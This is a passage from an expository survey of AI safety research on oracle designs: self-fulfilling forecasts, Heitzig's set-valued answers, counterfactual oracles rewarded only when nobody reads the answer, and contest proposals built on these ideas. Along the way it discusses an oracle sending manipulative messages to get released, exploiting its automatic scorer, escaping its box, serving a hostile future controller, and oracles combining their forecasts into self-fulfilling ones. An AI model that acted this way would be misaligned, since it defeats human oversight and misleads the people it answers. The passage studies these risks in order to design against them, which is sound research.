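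Other proper rules break ties among self-consistent answers arbitrarily. Under the rule 2Fo − o², which sends the company forecast up without limit, a self-consistent answer p to a yes-or-no question earns an expected score of p², so the highest such answer scores best. When the founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, the best of the three self-consistent answers is 90%. But if she asked how likely it was to fail, the self-consistent answers would be 10%, 20% and 90%, and the best would be a 90% chance of failure.

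### Answering with a set

Heitzig argues that people consult an oracle to act on its answer, so a prediction that assumes nobody reads it describes a world the questioner does not live in. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report every value in a set determined by a fixed rule. The answer can still influence what happens, but the oracle no longer chooses which value to report.

To apply the rule, the oracle needs a reaction function for sets as well as single numbers. Let f(C) be the outcome after the oracle announces the set C. Announcing the empty set means declining to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline, which is 40% in the startup example.

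Heitzig rejects the natural requirement that the outcome of announcing a set C should lie in C, because it is too weak. The whole range from 0% to 100% always satisfies it. The single answers 10% and 90% also satisfy it, but they have no value in common, so there is no smallest set for the oracle to report, and it would again have to choose between them.

The requirement also ignores what people do with a range. Someone who hears "between 10% and 40%" may settle on "about 20%" and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires the set to cover every narrower reading of itself. Whichever part of the set people adopt, the outcome must still be in the set, and the set must contain nothing except such outcomes:

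C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The narrower reading can be wrong even when the announced range is right. If the oracle announces a profit between 6 and 10.5 and everyone takes that to mean 8, the profit will be 4.2 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.

The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this requirement. The proof that a smallest set exists does not need the reaction function to be continuous. Let F(C) be the set of outcomes of all the readings of C. A larger set has more readings, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). A set C is closed off if it contains every outcome in F(C). The full range from 0 to 1 is closed off, so at least one such set exists. Let M be the set of values that all closed-off sets have in common.

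1. Any reading of M is also a reading of every closed-off set, so its outcome lies in all of them and therefore in M. This means that M is closed off.
2. Since F(M) lies inside M, any reading of F(M) is a reading of M, and its outcome is in F(M) by definition. So F(M) is closed off too.
3. M lies inside every closed-off set, including F(M). Since F(M) also lies inside M, the two are equal.

M therefore meets Heitzig's requirement. It is the smallest set that does, because any other such set is closed off and so contains M. This is a case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem. The predictions 10% and 90% are no longer competing answers, because declining to answer counts as a reading of every set. Any set that qualifies must therefore contain the baseline of 40%, and neither number does so on its own. If the answer has no effect on the outcome, M contains only the ordinary forecast.

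### From the baseline to an equilibrium

The smallest set can be awkward to report because it may consist of scattered points. Heitzig's simplest result concerns oracles that must report an unbroken interval. It assumes that the outcome varies continuously with a single announced number and never falls when that number rises. It also assumes that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside the span of outcomes that the individual numbers in the range would produce. Under these conditions, the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that a forecaster would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting the forecast.

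This is because each end of the interval can move only as far as the reaction function carries it. The interval starts as the baseline alone. The reaction to the baseline is the first corrected forecast, so the interval must stretch to include it, then to include the reaction to that forecast, and so on. Because the reaction never falls as the forecast rises, the corrections all move in one direction. They settle at the first self-consistent forecast in their path, where the reaction equals the forecast and the interval stops growing.

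Heitzig extends the method beyond probabilities, so it can be applied to the company's profit. Suppose the profit must lie between 0 and 20, and readers react to a range as they would to its midpoint. (Both assumptions go beyond the original example, which covers only single forecasts.) The corrections are 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53, 9.92 and so on, approaching 10.5, and the oracle reports a profit between 6 and 10.5. If readers believe the reported range, they react to its midpoint of 8.25, and the profit is 9.15. If they believe the bottom of the range, the profit is 7.8, and if they believe the top, it is 10.5. All three profits fall within the range.

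The traffic forecast doesn't meet the condition that the reaction never falls as the prediction rises, because predicting a longer delay shortens the real one. Another of Heitzig's results covers all linear reactions, rising or falling. In the traffic example, the corrections alternate down and up through 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25 minutes, and the oracle reports a delay of between 5 and 10 minutes.

### What the set costs

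The top of the company's range is 75% higher than the bottom. The fund manager probably needs one number for the budget, and picking one changes the profit. So the reader now makes the choice that Heitzig took away from the oracle, though the reader may be the right person to make it. Part of the range is also misleading, because no reading of the report leads to a profit between 6 and 7.8. Those values are included only because the interval has to extend without a gap to the baseline, which is the profit if the oracle declines to answer.

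The answer also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the interval theorem applies to the startup. If the baseline is 79%, just below the tipping point, the corrections lower the forecast and the oracle reports 10% to 79%. If the baseline is 81%, they raise it and the oracle reports 81% to 90%. A two-point error in estimating the baseline can therefore change the low end of the reported interval from 81% to 10%. Heitzig thinks it is correct to leave out the other self-consistent answers, because a forecaster who starts honestly from the baseline would never reach them. But a founder with a baseline of 40% would hear "10% to 40%" and would not learn that a confident forecast of 90% would also have come true.

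Heitzig offers a variant that must include the baseline and every self-consistent single answer. For the startup, it yields a range of 10% to 90%, which treats the three answers evenly but gives the founder little information. In Heitzig's worked example, uncertainty unsettles the founder, and giving her the whole range leads to a success rate of about 41%, close to what she would have had with no answer. Her reaction to uncertainty also violates the condition on ranges. If the set doesn't have to be an unbroken interval, the smallest set then consists of every value from 10% to about 26%, plus separate points up to 40%. Designers have to decide in advance whether to use the smallest set or the variant, and whether to require an unbroken interval.

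The method also needs estimates of how people would react to every possible answer, but events test only the answer the oracle gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. It affects safety as well as accuracy, because a system that skewed its estimates for untested answers could shift the reported range. Heitzig proposes that one network estimate the reactions and a separate, fixed search compute the set. The network would be trained without any signal about which set the search selected. The baseline is easier to check than the other estimates, because the designers can withhold an answer and see what happens.

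## Rewarding the system only when nobody reads its answer

Heitzig's method removes the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers. Nine years earlier, Armstrong and O'Rourke had kept that choice but changed when the oracle is rewarded. They start from a design that is safe but useless, in which the operators switch the oracle off as soon as it has answered, before anyone reads the answer. The oracle cannot gain from what readers do, but it also never receives a reward, so it has no reason to prefer a good answer to a bad one. Their counterfactual oracle is rewarded only on a few random occasions, called erasure events, when nobody ever reads the answer.

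### One question, step by step

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can look up later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle returns a number o without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. A random draw decides whether this is an erasure event, E. The probability is small, say one in a hundred.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
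5. With an erasure, the answer goes to an automatic system and to nobody else. That system waits for the year to end, takes the real profit from a source the designers chose beforehand, and pays the oracle the score S(F, o). Then the episode ends.

The whole arrangement fits in one formula, where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

### Why the best answer ignores the readers

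The expected reward averages over the two cases, and the case with readers contributes nothing. Writing 𝔼 for the expected value, to keep it apart from the event E,

𝔼[R] = P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E]

The draw is random, so P(E) is the same whatever the oracle answers. It shrinks every answer's expected reward by the same factor and does not change which answer is best. The oracle therefore has to maximise its expected score in erasure events. In those events nobody reads o, so o cannot affect F, and 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o. That was the condition a published forecast broke. With the condition restored, a proper rule gives the highest expected score to

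o = 𝔼(F | E)

which is the profit to expect if nobody ever sees the forecast.

For the company on course to earn 6, the table compares a reward based on the published outcome with one given only in erasure events, which have a one in a hundred chance of happening. Both rewards use squared error.

| Answer | Reward when the oracle is scored on the published outcome | Expected reward when only erasures count |
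|---|---|---|
| 6 | −3.24 | 0 |
| 7.8 | −1.17 | −0.03 |
| 10.5 | 0 | −0.20 |

The ranking of the three answers reverses, and the self-consistent answer of 10.5, which would have scored perfectly if published, now scores worst. The rule 2Fo − o², under which the published forecast rose without limit, also works properly again. With F fixed at 6, it equals 36 − (o − 6)², which peaks at o = 6.

A manipulative answer doesn't earn the oracle more reward either. In the toy model, e is the message that gets the oracle released. If people read e, the episode has already ended with a reward of 0, so being released can't increase the reward. If an erasure occurs, e goes to a program that can only compare it with a profit figure.

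All of this depends on the draw being independent of the answer. Suppose an operator skimmed the answers and erased the dull ones. The oracle gets 0 when its answer is read and a squared-error score, which is never above 0, when its answer is erased. It would therefore have a reason to write answers that look interesting.

### The diagram with two worlds

Everitt and colleagues describe the procedure as a coin flip between two modes and check which arrows each mode removes from the causal influence diagram. In read mode the reward is always 0, so no arrow leads to it. In reward mode nobody reads the answer, so there is no arrow from the answer to the state of the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world through its answer and the ability to do so.

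Their other 2019 paper puts both modes into one picture, called a twin network, which contains two copies of the world. For the profit oracle it looks like this:

question → answer → readers' decisions → actual profit

answer → reward ← profit if nobody reads the answer

The same background facts, such as the company's costs and the state of the economy, affect both versions of the profit. The oracle has no control incentive over either version, because its answer can affect only the actual profit, while its reward depends on the unread profit. The answer therefore affects the reward only through the direct arrow between them, which represents the reward for accuracy. Everitt and colleagues expect the same device to help with incentive problems in many settings besides oracles.

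### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design in their simulated market. If nobody sees a forecast, the profits of the 26 companies are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It received a code for one company and predicted that company's profit. It learned only from erased episodes.

Its average squared error on hidden answers fell to zero, while its error on published answers levelled off well above zero. The reaction function gives the size of that second error. Take a company that would earn x if nobody saw a forecast. The trained oracle answers x, the published profit is 0.7x + 0.6x = 1.3x, and the forecast misses by 0.3x, for a squared error of 0.09x². The squares of the numbers from 0 to 25 average 212.5, so if all the companies come up equally often the error settles at

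0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19

That is a typical miss of about 4.4, compared with an average profit of 12.5 without a forecast. More training cannot reduce it, because the network already answers its question perfectly, and that question is about a world in which nobody reads the answer.

The counterfactual oracle's public forecasts are less accurate than those of an oracle that gives self-consistent answers, but they inflate profits by 30%, compared with 75% for the self-consistent oracle.

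The experiment shows that a network can learn the hidden profits from erased episodes alone. It can't show much about manipulation, because a network that maps 26 codes to 26 numbers cannot plan a deception, and the formula for profits determined the outcome before training.

### Other ways to build it

Armstrong later showed, in answer to a question from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that the design does not need a reward function. In this version, the oracle predicts the next observation in a series. Sometimes nobody sees the prediction, and a special erasure message goes into the record. The oracle always gives its best prediction on the assumption that the erasure message comes next, whether or not it does. Armstrong finds this easier to interpret than ordinary sequence prediction because the definition is not circular. The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its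 prediction.

Running the same oracle without that assumption gives a self-confirming prediction. The gap between the two predictions indicates how much an answer could change the outcome it predicts. For the company on course to earn 6, the prediction would be 6 with the assumption and 10.5 without it. An operator who saw that gap would know to be careful with the forecast.

Christiano's own version, in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, starts from the usual machine learning routine of collecting and labelling examples, training a system on them, and then deploying it. The world may change after training, and the examples may contain accidental patterns that do not hold in use. Counterfactual oversight deals with both problems by labelling a random subset of the real cases while the system is running, chosen only after the system has made its decision. If the system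 cannot predict the choice, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the cases it is used for. Christiano expects this to be overkill for most systems, and values it mainly as a check that some practical method would still work for very capable ones.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the two proposals are the same idea, and that an "erasure" means that an episode has been picked for training. People may look at the question in such an episode, and may even work out the correct label themselves, as long as nobody reads the oracle's answer before it is scored. In Christiano's application a person provides the label, and Dai explains that the system does what it thinks a human would have told it to do if consulted.

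*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that never has to erase an answer, so users see every one. The oracle acts only by displaying text on a screen. It learns a model of the real world, then makes an altered copy of the model in which people always see a blank screen. It chooses the text that best predicts what happens in the altered copy and displays that text in the real world.

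The drawback is that the system must predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, a situation that never appears in its records. Holtman points out that real erasures supply this experience and can be seen as a form of exploration. Old records in which people received an answer to an unrelated question might serve as a substitute, since such an answer tells them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

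A more recent variant puts the erasure in the question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals. Users could ask it how likely an event is, assuming its output is deleted immediately. They could still read every answer, but if the assumption contradicts the system's training data, the probability is undefined and any number could count as correct. The paper also suggests running a second copy to judge whether revealing the first copy's answer could do harm, without altering that answer. The same research programme now relies more on training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require that the effects of deployed predictions never serve as a reward.

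### Learning from rare erasures

Nobody can use an erased answer, so operators will want erasures to be rare, and then the oracle learns slowly. If one answer in a hundred is erased, getting 500 scored forecasts takes about 50,000 questions, and a year-ahead forecast can't be scored for a year. Operators can address this by first training the oracle on old questions whose outcomes are known, then using erasures only to keep up with changes. The oracle then resembles any other system that is trained and then deployed, but the random draw adds Christiano's guarantee, because a capable system might distinguish old questions from live ones but cannot tell which live questions will end in an erasure.

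The guarantee covers typical behaviour better than rare disasters. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a hundred million questions produce about a hundred dangerous answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased and scored, people read about 99 of them and about one is scored.

The reward of 0 also causes a practical problem in training. It is harmless in the formula, where it affects every answer equally. But a learning algorithm treats an episode with reward 0 as data, and under squared error 0 is the best possible score. If people read 99 answers out of 100, those 99 records would show a perfect result for whatever the oracle happened to say, and the algorithm could learn about accuracy only from the remaining one. Skipping the update when people read the answer solves this. Armstrong and O'Rourke did so in their experiment, in which the network got no feedback from published forecasts.

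An untrained oracle also tries out roughly random answers. People read nearly all of them, and nothing in the reward stops one from being dangerous. The risk is negligible for random text, because there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces and nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards the harmful ones. This argument is less convincing for a language model, which has learned from human writing and produces fluent, persuasive text from the start. Operators can reduce the risk by reading no answers until the errors on erased answers are small, though a low average error doesn't rule out a rare bad answer.

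### The scorer and the end of the episode

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the automatic scorer cannot be manipulated. Dai originally thought this would be easy to arrange, since the scorer only has to compute the distance between two numbers. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected in the discussion under Dai's post that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Making the scorer hard to hack is another form of boxing, and the system inside is still "looking for ways to hurt you". In an erasure event, nobody is allowed to look at the answer, so nobody would notice if it were written to exploit the scorer.

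Dai replied that the risk still seems much smaller than when people see the answer before the score is settled. Christiano added that gradient descent, the standard training method, would not steer a system towards such hacking. The method adjusts the system's parameters to reduce the computed distance, and nothing in that calculation favours tampering with the machine that performs it.

Dai then found a harder problem. Training might produce a system that tries to be accurate, or one that tries to get a good number out of the scorer. Both behave identically in every episode without tampering, so we cannot distinguish them by their scores. Even the system that tries to be accurate could change the outcome to match its answer if it ever got out of its box. A safe oracle would have to minimise its error while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, which Dai calls "a rather unnatural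 kind of agent".

The source of the outcome data also needs protection. Dai describes an oracle that expects a hostile government or another AI to take control of its reward signal before the episode ends. The oracle would then score highest by giving the answer that the future controller will reward, and people would read that answer today. For this reason, Dai rejects Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as both safe and useful.

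Shutting the oracle down fixes when its reward stops, but doesn't by itself ensure the intended result, that the oracle has nothing to gain from what happens next. *underspecification of oracle ai* classifies oracles by whether they predict the real world or a counterfactual one and, independently, by whether they choose an answer only for its results within the current episode. An oracle that cared about its successors' scores could use today's answer to help them with similar questions tomorrow.

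Whether training would produce such an oracle depends on the method. Christiano says that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward within each episode. Dai argues that gradient descent works from the current episode's error, so it should move away from parameters that accept a larger error now for smaller ones later. One commenter described a method that lacks this property. It scrambles a system's parameters whenever the system fails an episode and leaves them alone when it succeeds. Although the algorithm uses only the current episode's result, the systems that survive a long run will be those whose behaviour leads to success in later episodes too.

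Evan Hubinger, also a safety researcher, thought the problem could arise even under ordinary training, because a system that cares about the future in general may be simpler, and so easier for training to find, than one that stops caring at an artificial boundary. Nobody in that discussion had evidence from trained systems. If Hubinger is right, erasures offer little protection against such a system, because when one answer in a hundred is erased, there is still a 99% chance that somebody will read e if the oracle sends it.

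## What can be asked when the answer assumes nobody reads it

If training does produce an oracle that picks its answers only for their scores in erasure events, those answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. This limits which questions are worth asking.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment in an erasure event and the scorer receives the result. If nobody runs the test, the scorer has nothing to compare the answer with, and a false answer scores as well as a true one. Operators therefore have to decide in advance what they will do after an erasure, and then pay to do it.

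Heitzig also objects that the questioner does not live in the world the answer describes. In the startup example, an oracle that assumes nobody is reading would answer 40%, the baseline. Once the questioner and her investors have read that figure, the chance falls to about 31%. Heitzig directs this objection at recent designs that rely on such questions, including the one by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) in *The Scientist AI*.

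How much the objection matters depends on the question. In a 2019 forum post, *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful to ask an oracle, and announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020). The entries for counterfactual oracles fall roughly into four classes.

### Facts the answer cannot change

One contestant imagined a laboratory that had treated 100 mice for cancer five years earlier and recorded how long each lived. The oracle writes a program that predicts a mouse's survival from a description of its cancer and treatment. In an erasure event, a machine runs the program on the 100 records and scores it for accuracy and shortness. Without the reward for shortness, the oracle could submit itself as the program.

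Reading an answer today can't change how long those mice lived, so Heitzig's objection doesn't apply here. Hiding the answer until it is scored is still useful, because a persuasive answer might otherwise lead someone to alter the records.

Other entries asked for mathematical proofs that a proof checker could verify, or for game-playing programs that could beat a given opponent. A machine can score these within minutes, so erasures add very little work, and it can also check the answers that people do read. But most questions about the future can't be checked this way.

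### Warnings

Dai proposed asking the oracle to predict crimes so that the police could prevent them. In an erasure event, a machine compares the predictions with a database of the crimes that happened.

Suppose a burglary has an 80% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that the chance falls by 7 percentage points for every 10 points in the published forecast. The self-consistent forecast is about 47%, but the police can't learn from it how serious the threat is or how much their response will help. An oracle rewarded only in erasure events, when nobody reads its answer, forecasts 80%. When the police read that forecast and respond, the chance drops to 24%.

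The forecast of 80% is far too high, as Heitzig's objection implies, but it is the number the police need. Similarly, a doctor who says that an infection would be fatal without treatment isn't wrong just because the patient takes antibiotics. The police can't learn from the forecast which response would work, or what the burglars will do instead.

In an erasure event nobody receives the warning, so the crime goes ahead unless the police learn of it some other way. If the operators gave in and read the warning, the scores would no longer be based on a world without warnings.

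Dai also pointed out that the oracle can't learn to predict an event that destroys the oracle or its scorer, because no score arrives. A forecast without disasters could therefore give false reassurance. Another contestant suggested rewarding the oracle immediately as if an attack were going to happen, then correcting the reward if the scorer survived. Dai replied that this wouldn't help an oracle produced by machine learning, because training would use only the episodes in which the oracle survived. But some attacks fail and leave a record, so a prediction of a failed attack could still serve as a warning.

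### Human work predicted in advance

Armstrong thought the best questions for a counterfactual oracle were those that got it to report what people would have achieved by doing some difficult piece of work. He gave Dai the $350 prize for entries of this kind. One of them asks the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. With a period of three months and a list of ten posts, it works like this:

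1. The operators ask for the ten posts from the next three months that forum members will rank highest.
2. If the random draw produces an erasure, nobody reads the answer and the researchers carry on as usual. After three months, a machine learning model measures how similar the predicted posts are to the real top ten.
3. Otherwise, the researchers read the predicted posts now, and save up to three months of work.

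Dai expected this to be safe because the oracle would only show researchers posts like those they would have written themselves. For the same reason, it would mostly give them what they could have produced anyway, only faster. The predicted posts would also include any mistakes that the forum's members would have voted for.

Similarity is also a cruder measure than the error in a profit forecast. If the top post is equally likely to present either of two unrelated ideas, the answer with the highest expected similarity may be a vague mixture of the two, which is less useful than either. Dai also noted that the oracle's text might attack the similarity model, in which case the operators would need a simpler measure.

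Erasures would also be very rare. With one question every three months and one answer in a hundred erased, the first erasure would come after 25 years on average, so erasures could do little to correct what the oracle had learned from old posts.

Heitzig's objection matters little here. Researchers who have read the predicted posts won't write them again, so the prediction is wrong about what will appear on the forum, but a sound argument is still sound when people read it three months early. The prediction is misleading only when a post reports on events that reading the prediction would change.

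A commenter asked what would happen if another AI system wrote some of the future posts to manipulate their readers. Dai suggested predicting a private forum used only by a safety team.

A contestant who posts as cousin_it proposed a more open-ended version. You promise that if you don't see the oracle's answer, you will wait a week and then write the most useful message you can to your past self. The oracle predicts that message. You can decide with hindsight what was worth knowing, such as the location of a disaster or the winning lottery numbers. The lottery numbers would still be right after you read them, because buying a ticket doesn't affect the draw, but a tip about a share price could fail because acting on it moves the price. cousin_it also warned that a hostile future AI could write the message instead of you.

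In another of Dai's entries, the oracle predicts which action a committee of people would recommend, and a machine carries it out. In an erasure event, the committee actually meets. The scorer checks only whether the oracle predicted the recommendation correctly, so nobody has to find out whether the advice was good. The committee can also recommend asking the oracle what would happen if they took some action, and whenever the answer to that question is erased, someone has to actually try the action. By repeating these steps quickly, the committee could in effect run a very capable agent. But nobody would read the answers before the machine acted on them, which removes one of the main reasons for using an oracle.

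### Hubinger's recursive scheme

Hubinger wanted the oracle to predict better work than people could do alone. In an erasure event, a person answers the question and may ask the oracle smaller questions. An automatic system then compares the person's answer with the oracle's hidden one. As the oracle improves, the person gets better help and gives better answers, which become the oracle's new target.

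The main answer stays hidden, but the person reads most of the answers to the smaller questions. With ten smaller questions and a one in a hundred chance that each answer is erased, the person reads 9.9 answers on average. Dai worried that the oracle might shape those answers to make the main one easier to predict.

Christiano replied that an oracle that cares only about the current question would gain nothing by this, and that one that cares about other questions would be a problem no matter how the operators arranged the questions. He also thought people should ask which systems training would select, instead of assuming that a system won't manipulate anyone because it would gain nothing by doing so.

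Hubinger considered giving the reward only when the answers to all the smaller questions were erased too. Dai pointed out that people would then have to do all the work themselves. If each question led to ten smaller ones, three levels deep, they would have to answer 1,111 questions by hand.

Another commenter described a worse failure, in which the oracle could answer every question with a persuasive argument for giving that same argument as the answer. A person who read it in reply to a smaller question would repeat it, and it would match the oracle's hidden answer perfectly. Erasures were supposed to make this kind of self-consistent answer pointless, but it can return because people again read the oracle's words before the score is settled. Armstrong awarded $50 each to Hubinger for the scheme and to Christiano for his criticism.

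### Advice that works only if people follow it

One contestant proposed having the oracle draft a nuclear arms agreement and scoring the draft by how many countries signed it. In an erasure event nobody reads the draft, so no country can sign it. Every draft gets the same score, so the oracle has no incentive to write a good one.

Operators can sometimes get around this by trying out the options themselves. Armstrong's example is choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. After an erasure, the operators pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and judge which did better. The oracle has to name the team most likely to beat a random rival. Its answer doesn't affect who gets the money, and the comparison takes place.

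The scoring rule matters because the oracle now chooses which event it forecasts. Suppose it names a team and gives the chance that the team will beat its rival. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule 2Fo − o², an honest forecast scores higher when the win is more likely, so the oracle names the team most likely to win. Under squared error, it could get a perfect score by naming a team certain to lose and giving it no chance.

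With a million projects, the random draw would almost never include the named team. The operators could instead ask for a forecast for every team and score only those for the two teams they funded.

Even then, the answer describes a team that got its money by lottery. A team that knows an oracle chose it might attract better staff, or might relax. For most research projects, this effect probably matters less than the money. It matters a great deal for Heitzig's founder, whose success depends on what she and her investors believe after reading the forecast. No trial with a hidden answer can measure that effect, and Heitzig concludes that counterfactual designs have to leave such questions out.

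### Choosing a hypothetical world

Real erasures are slow and expensive. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider doing without them by treating a language model as a predictor of the text and images that the world produces. The prompt describes an observation, and the model predicts what else the observer would see. For example, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. The user gets a prediction of the human work without waiting for anyone to do it, but the answer is never checked against a real event.

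The model also has to guess everything about the hypothetical world that the prompt leaves out. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution existed. When they also labelled the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote the introduction to a paper that claimed to present a full solution. The label changed what sort of document the model was predicting, but it isn't clear that the result was the model's best attempt at a solution.

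A bigger danger is that the model may predict the work of another AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess from 1990 was probably played by people, but one from 2022 was probably played by computers. Similarly, if asked for research far beyond what people could do, the model may predict what a hostile AI would write.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hostile AI already being active, and that such an AI would certainly publish whatever the prompt describes. If people have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the requested research within a year, the hostile AI is the author in about 91% of the worlds that fit the prompt. If people have a 1 in 10 chance, its share falls to about 1%. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking for less. Users could start with modest requests, make them gradually more ambitious, and stop when the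 answers no longer improve.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider a hypothetical version of an erasure. The prompt would describe people who had promised to let a random draw decide whether they would read the model's answer, and would state that the draw came out against reading it. In a real erasure the draw has happened, but here the model is given only the reported result, and might infer that a hostile AI had tampered with the draw. People in the hypothetical world might also read other AI systems' predictions of the model's answer. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the hypothetical world should probably contain no powerful AI.

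That strengthens Heitzig's objection. A proof from a world without advanced AI would be just as good, but a forecast of next year's economy from that world would be of little use in one that has it.

Later proposals are meant to answer questions about the reader's own world. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) removes the answer's effect on the outcome by making people's reaction part of the question. For example, the founder could ask how likely she is to succeed if her investors put in a certain amount.

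*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* addresses the separate problem that a prompt can specify only what someone observes. The proposed Scientist AI would treat a written statement as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate whether it was true. Users could then ask about a world where a claim is true, rather than one where somebody has published it.

Bengio and colleagues no longer assume that nobody reads the answer. Their predictor estimates what would happen if a particular answer were published, and a separate component searches for an answer that would still be accurate after publication. When several answers qualify, as in the founder's case, that component needs a rule for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues want designers to write the rule down in advance and open it to audit. One rule they suggest is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted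 probability of harm.

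## When several oracles or answers combine

A counterfactual oracle earns the most reward by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, but the reward doesn't specify what people read instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about the simplest way this can go wrong, in which an erasure hides the oracle's answer and the user asks a second oracle the same question.

### Asking again after an erasure

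E₁ and E₂ are the two oracles' erasure events. The user wants 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit if nobody sees either forecast. But the first oracle earns its reward whenever E₁ happens, so its best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), which averages mostly over cases where people read the second oracle's forecast.

Take the company on course to earn 6, and suppose each oracle has a one in a hundred chance of an erasure. If the user will never ask a third time, the second oracle answers 6, which raises the profit to 7.8 when people read it. The first oracle therefore does best by answering

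0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78

People usually read this first answer, and it pushes the profit to about 8.87. If the user would ask up to two more times, the first answer rises to 8.86, and with ten more times it reaches 10.47, close to 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that erasures were meant to avoid. This happens even if the user never asks twice, as long as the oracle expects a second question after an erasure.

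In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein think operators would be likely to ask again if an answer were hidden, perhaps in different words, because they want to know it. Answers to related questions can also reveal a hidden answer. If an erasure hides the profit forecast but people read the revenue and cost forecasts, they can work out profit by subtracting costs from revenue.

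A single random draw can cover a whole group of questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for this adds up the scores:

R = I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ))

The operators then have to recognise in advance which questions belong together. After an erasure, they also have no answer until the outcome is known.

### Two companies with an oracle each

A careful operator can still run into the same problem through somebody else's oracle. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what happens if nobody reads its own forecast, but people will still read the other oracle's.

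In the simulated market, suppose both oracles forecast the same company's profit, the two erasures are independent, and readers who see two equal forecasts react as they would to one. If DeepMind's oracle forecasts 6, the best answer for OpenAI's is about 7.8. DeepMind's oracle then does better with about 8.9, and so on. Each forecast is the best answer to the other only when both are about 10.4. With oracles from three AI companies, the figure is 10.499, because at least one other forecast almost always reaches the public.

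Here each oracle answers its question correctly and gains nothing from its own influence, yet the pair produces nearly the same forecast as a single oracle that people always read. When several answers are self-consistent, the pair can settle on any of them. For example, two oracles forecasting the success of Heitzig's startup would be accurate if both said 10% or if both said 90%, ignoring the small chance that erasures hide both answers.

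If both companies used the same random draw, the forecasts would return to 6, because both answers would disappear together. But the rival companies would have to agree on the draw, as would anyone else whose forecasting system people trust.

In practice, the two oracles would learn from data that both of them had influenced. A learning method has no regret if, in the long run, its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that if every company uses such a method, picking a random past round and using all the models from that round gives a stable combination. This means that no company could lower its expected loss on the resulting data by switching to one other model.

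The theorem holds no matter how strongly people react or how many companies take part. An earlier result by Narang and colleagues required the square root of the sum of the squares of the companies' influence numbers to be below 1. If each company has an influence number of 0.6, as in the simulated market, two companies meet that condition (0.85) but three do not (1.04).

Farina and Perdomo's guarantee concerns the whole history, so the forecasts in use can keep swinging. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) use a simple linear model of a market in which several funds forecast the same outcome and each forecast pushes the outcome the other way. If the funds update their models in small enough steps, the forecasts converge. But for any fixed step size, the forecasts can become chaotic once the funds' combined influence is large enough, so tiny initial differences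 lead to quite different forecasts later. In this model, a market can become unpredictable just because more forecasters join it.

### Scoring two oracles against each other

A second oracle can also help when a single oracle would score better by misleading the user. *Joint Scoring Rules* considers a user who asks what would happen under each of several actions and then picks the best one. Suppose action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25% of the time. If a single oracle forecasts both honestly, the user chooses A and the oracle's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time but forecasts B honestly, the user chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.56. B's outcome is easier to predict because B usually fails, so the oracle has an incentive to steer the user away from the better action.

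The remedy is to ask two oracles and give each one its own score minus the other's. An oracle then gains nothing by steering the user towards an easier question, because that would raise both scores equally. If the user also believes the more favourable forecast for each action, an oracle that understates action A can lose to one that forecasts it honestly and gets it chosen. Hudson proves that under these conditions, in every equilibrium, the user takes the best action and both oracles forecast it honestly. Their forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, since they are never tested.

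Hudson also tried this with small neural networks that forecast which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions. A simulated user chose an action based on the forecasts, and the training let the networks learn from their influence on that choice. With an ordinary score, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action and less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results soon stopped improving. With the competitive score, the user's results kept improving.

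The proof assumes that both oracles know the same facts and can gain nothing except their scores. If a message could get both of them released and fully rewarded, they would no longer be competing.

### A world that builds another oracle

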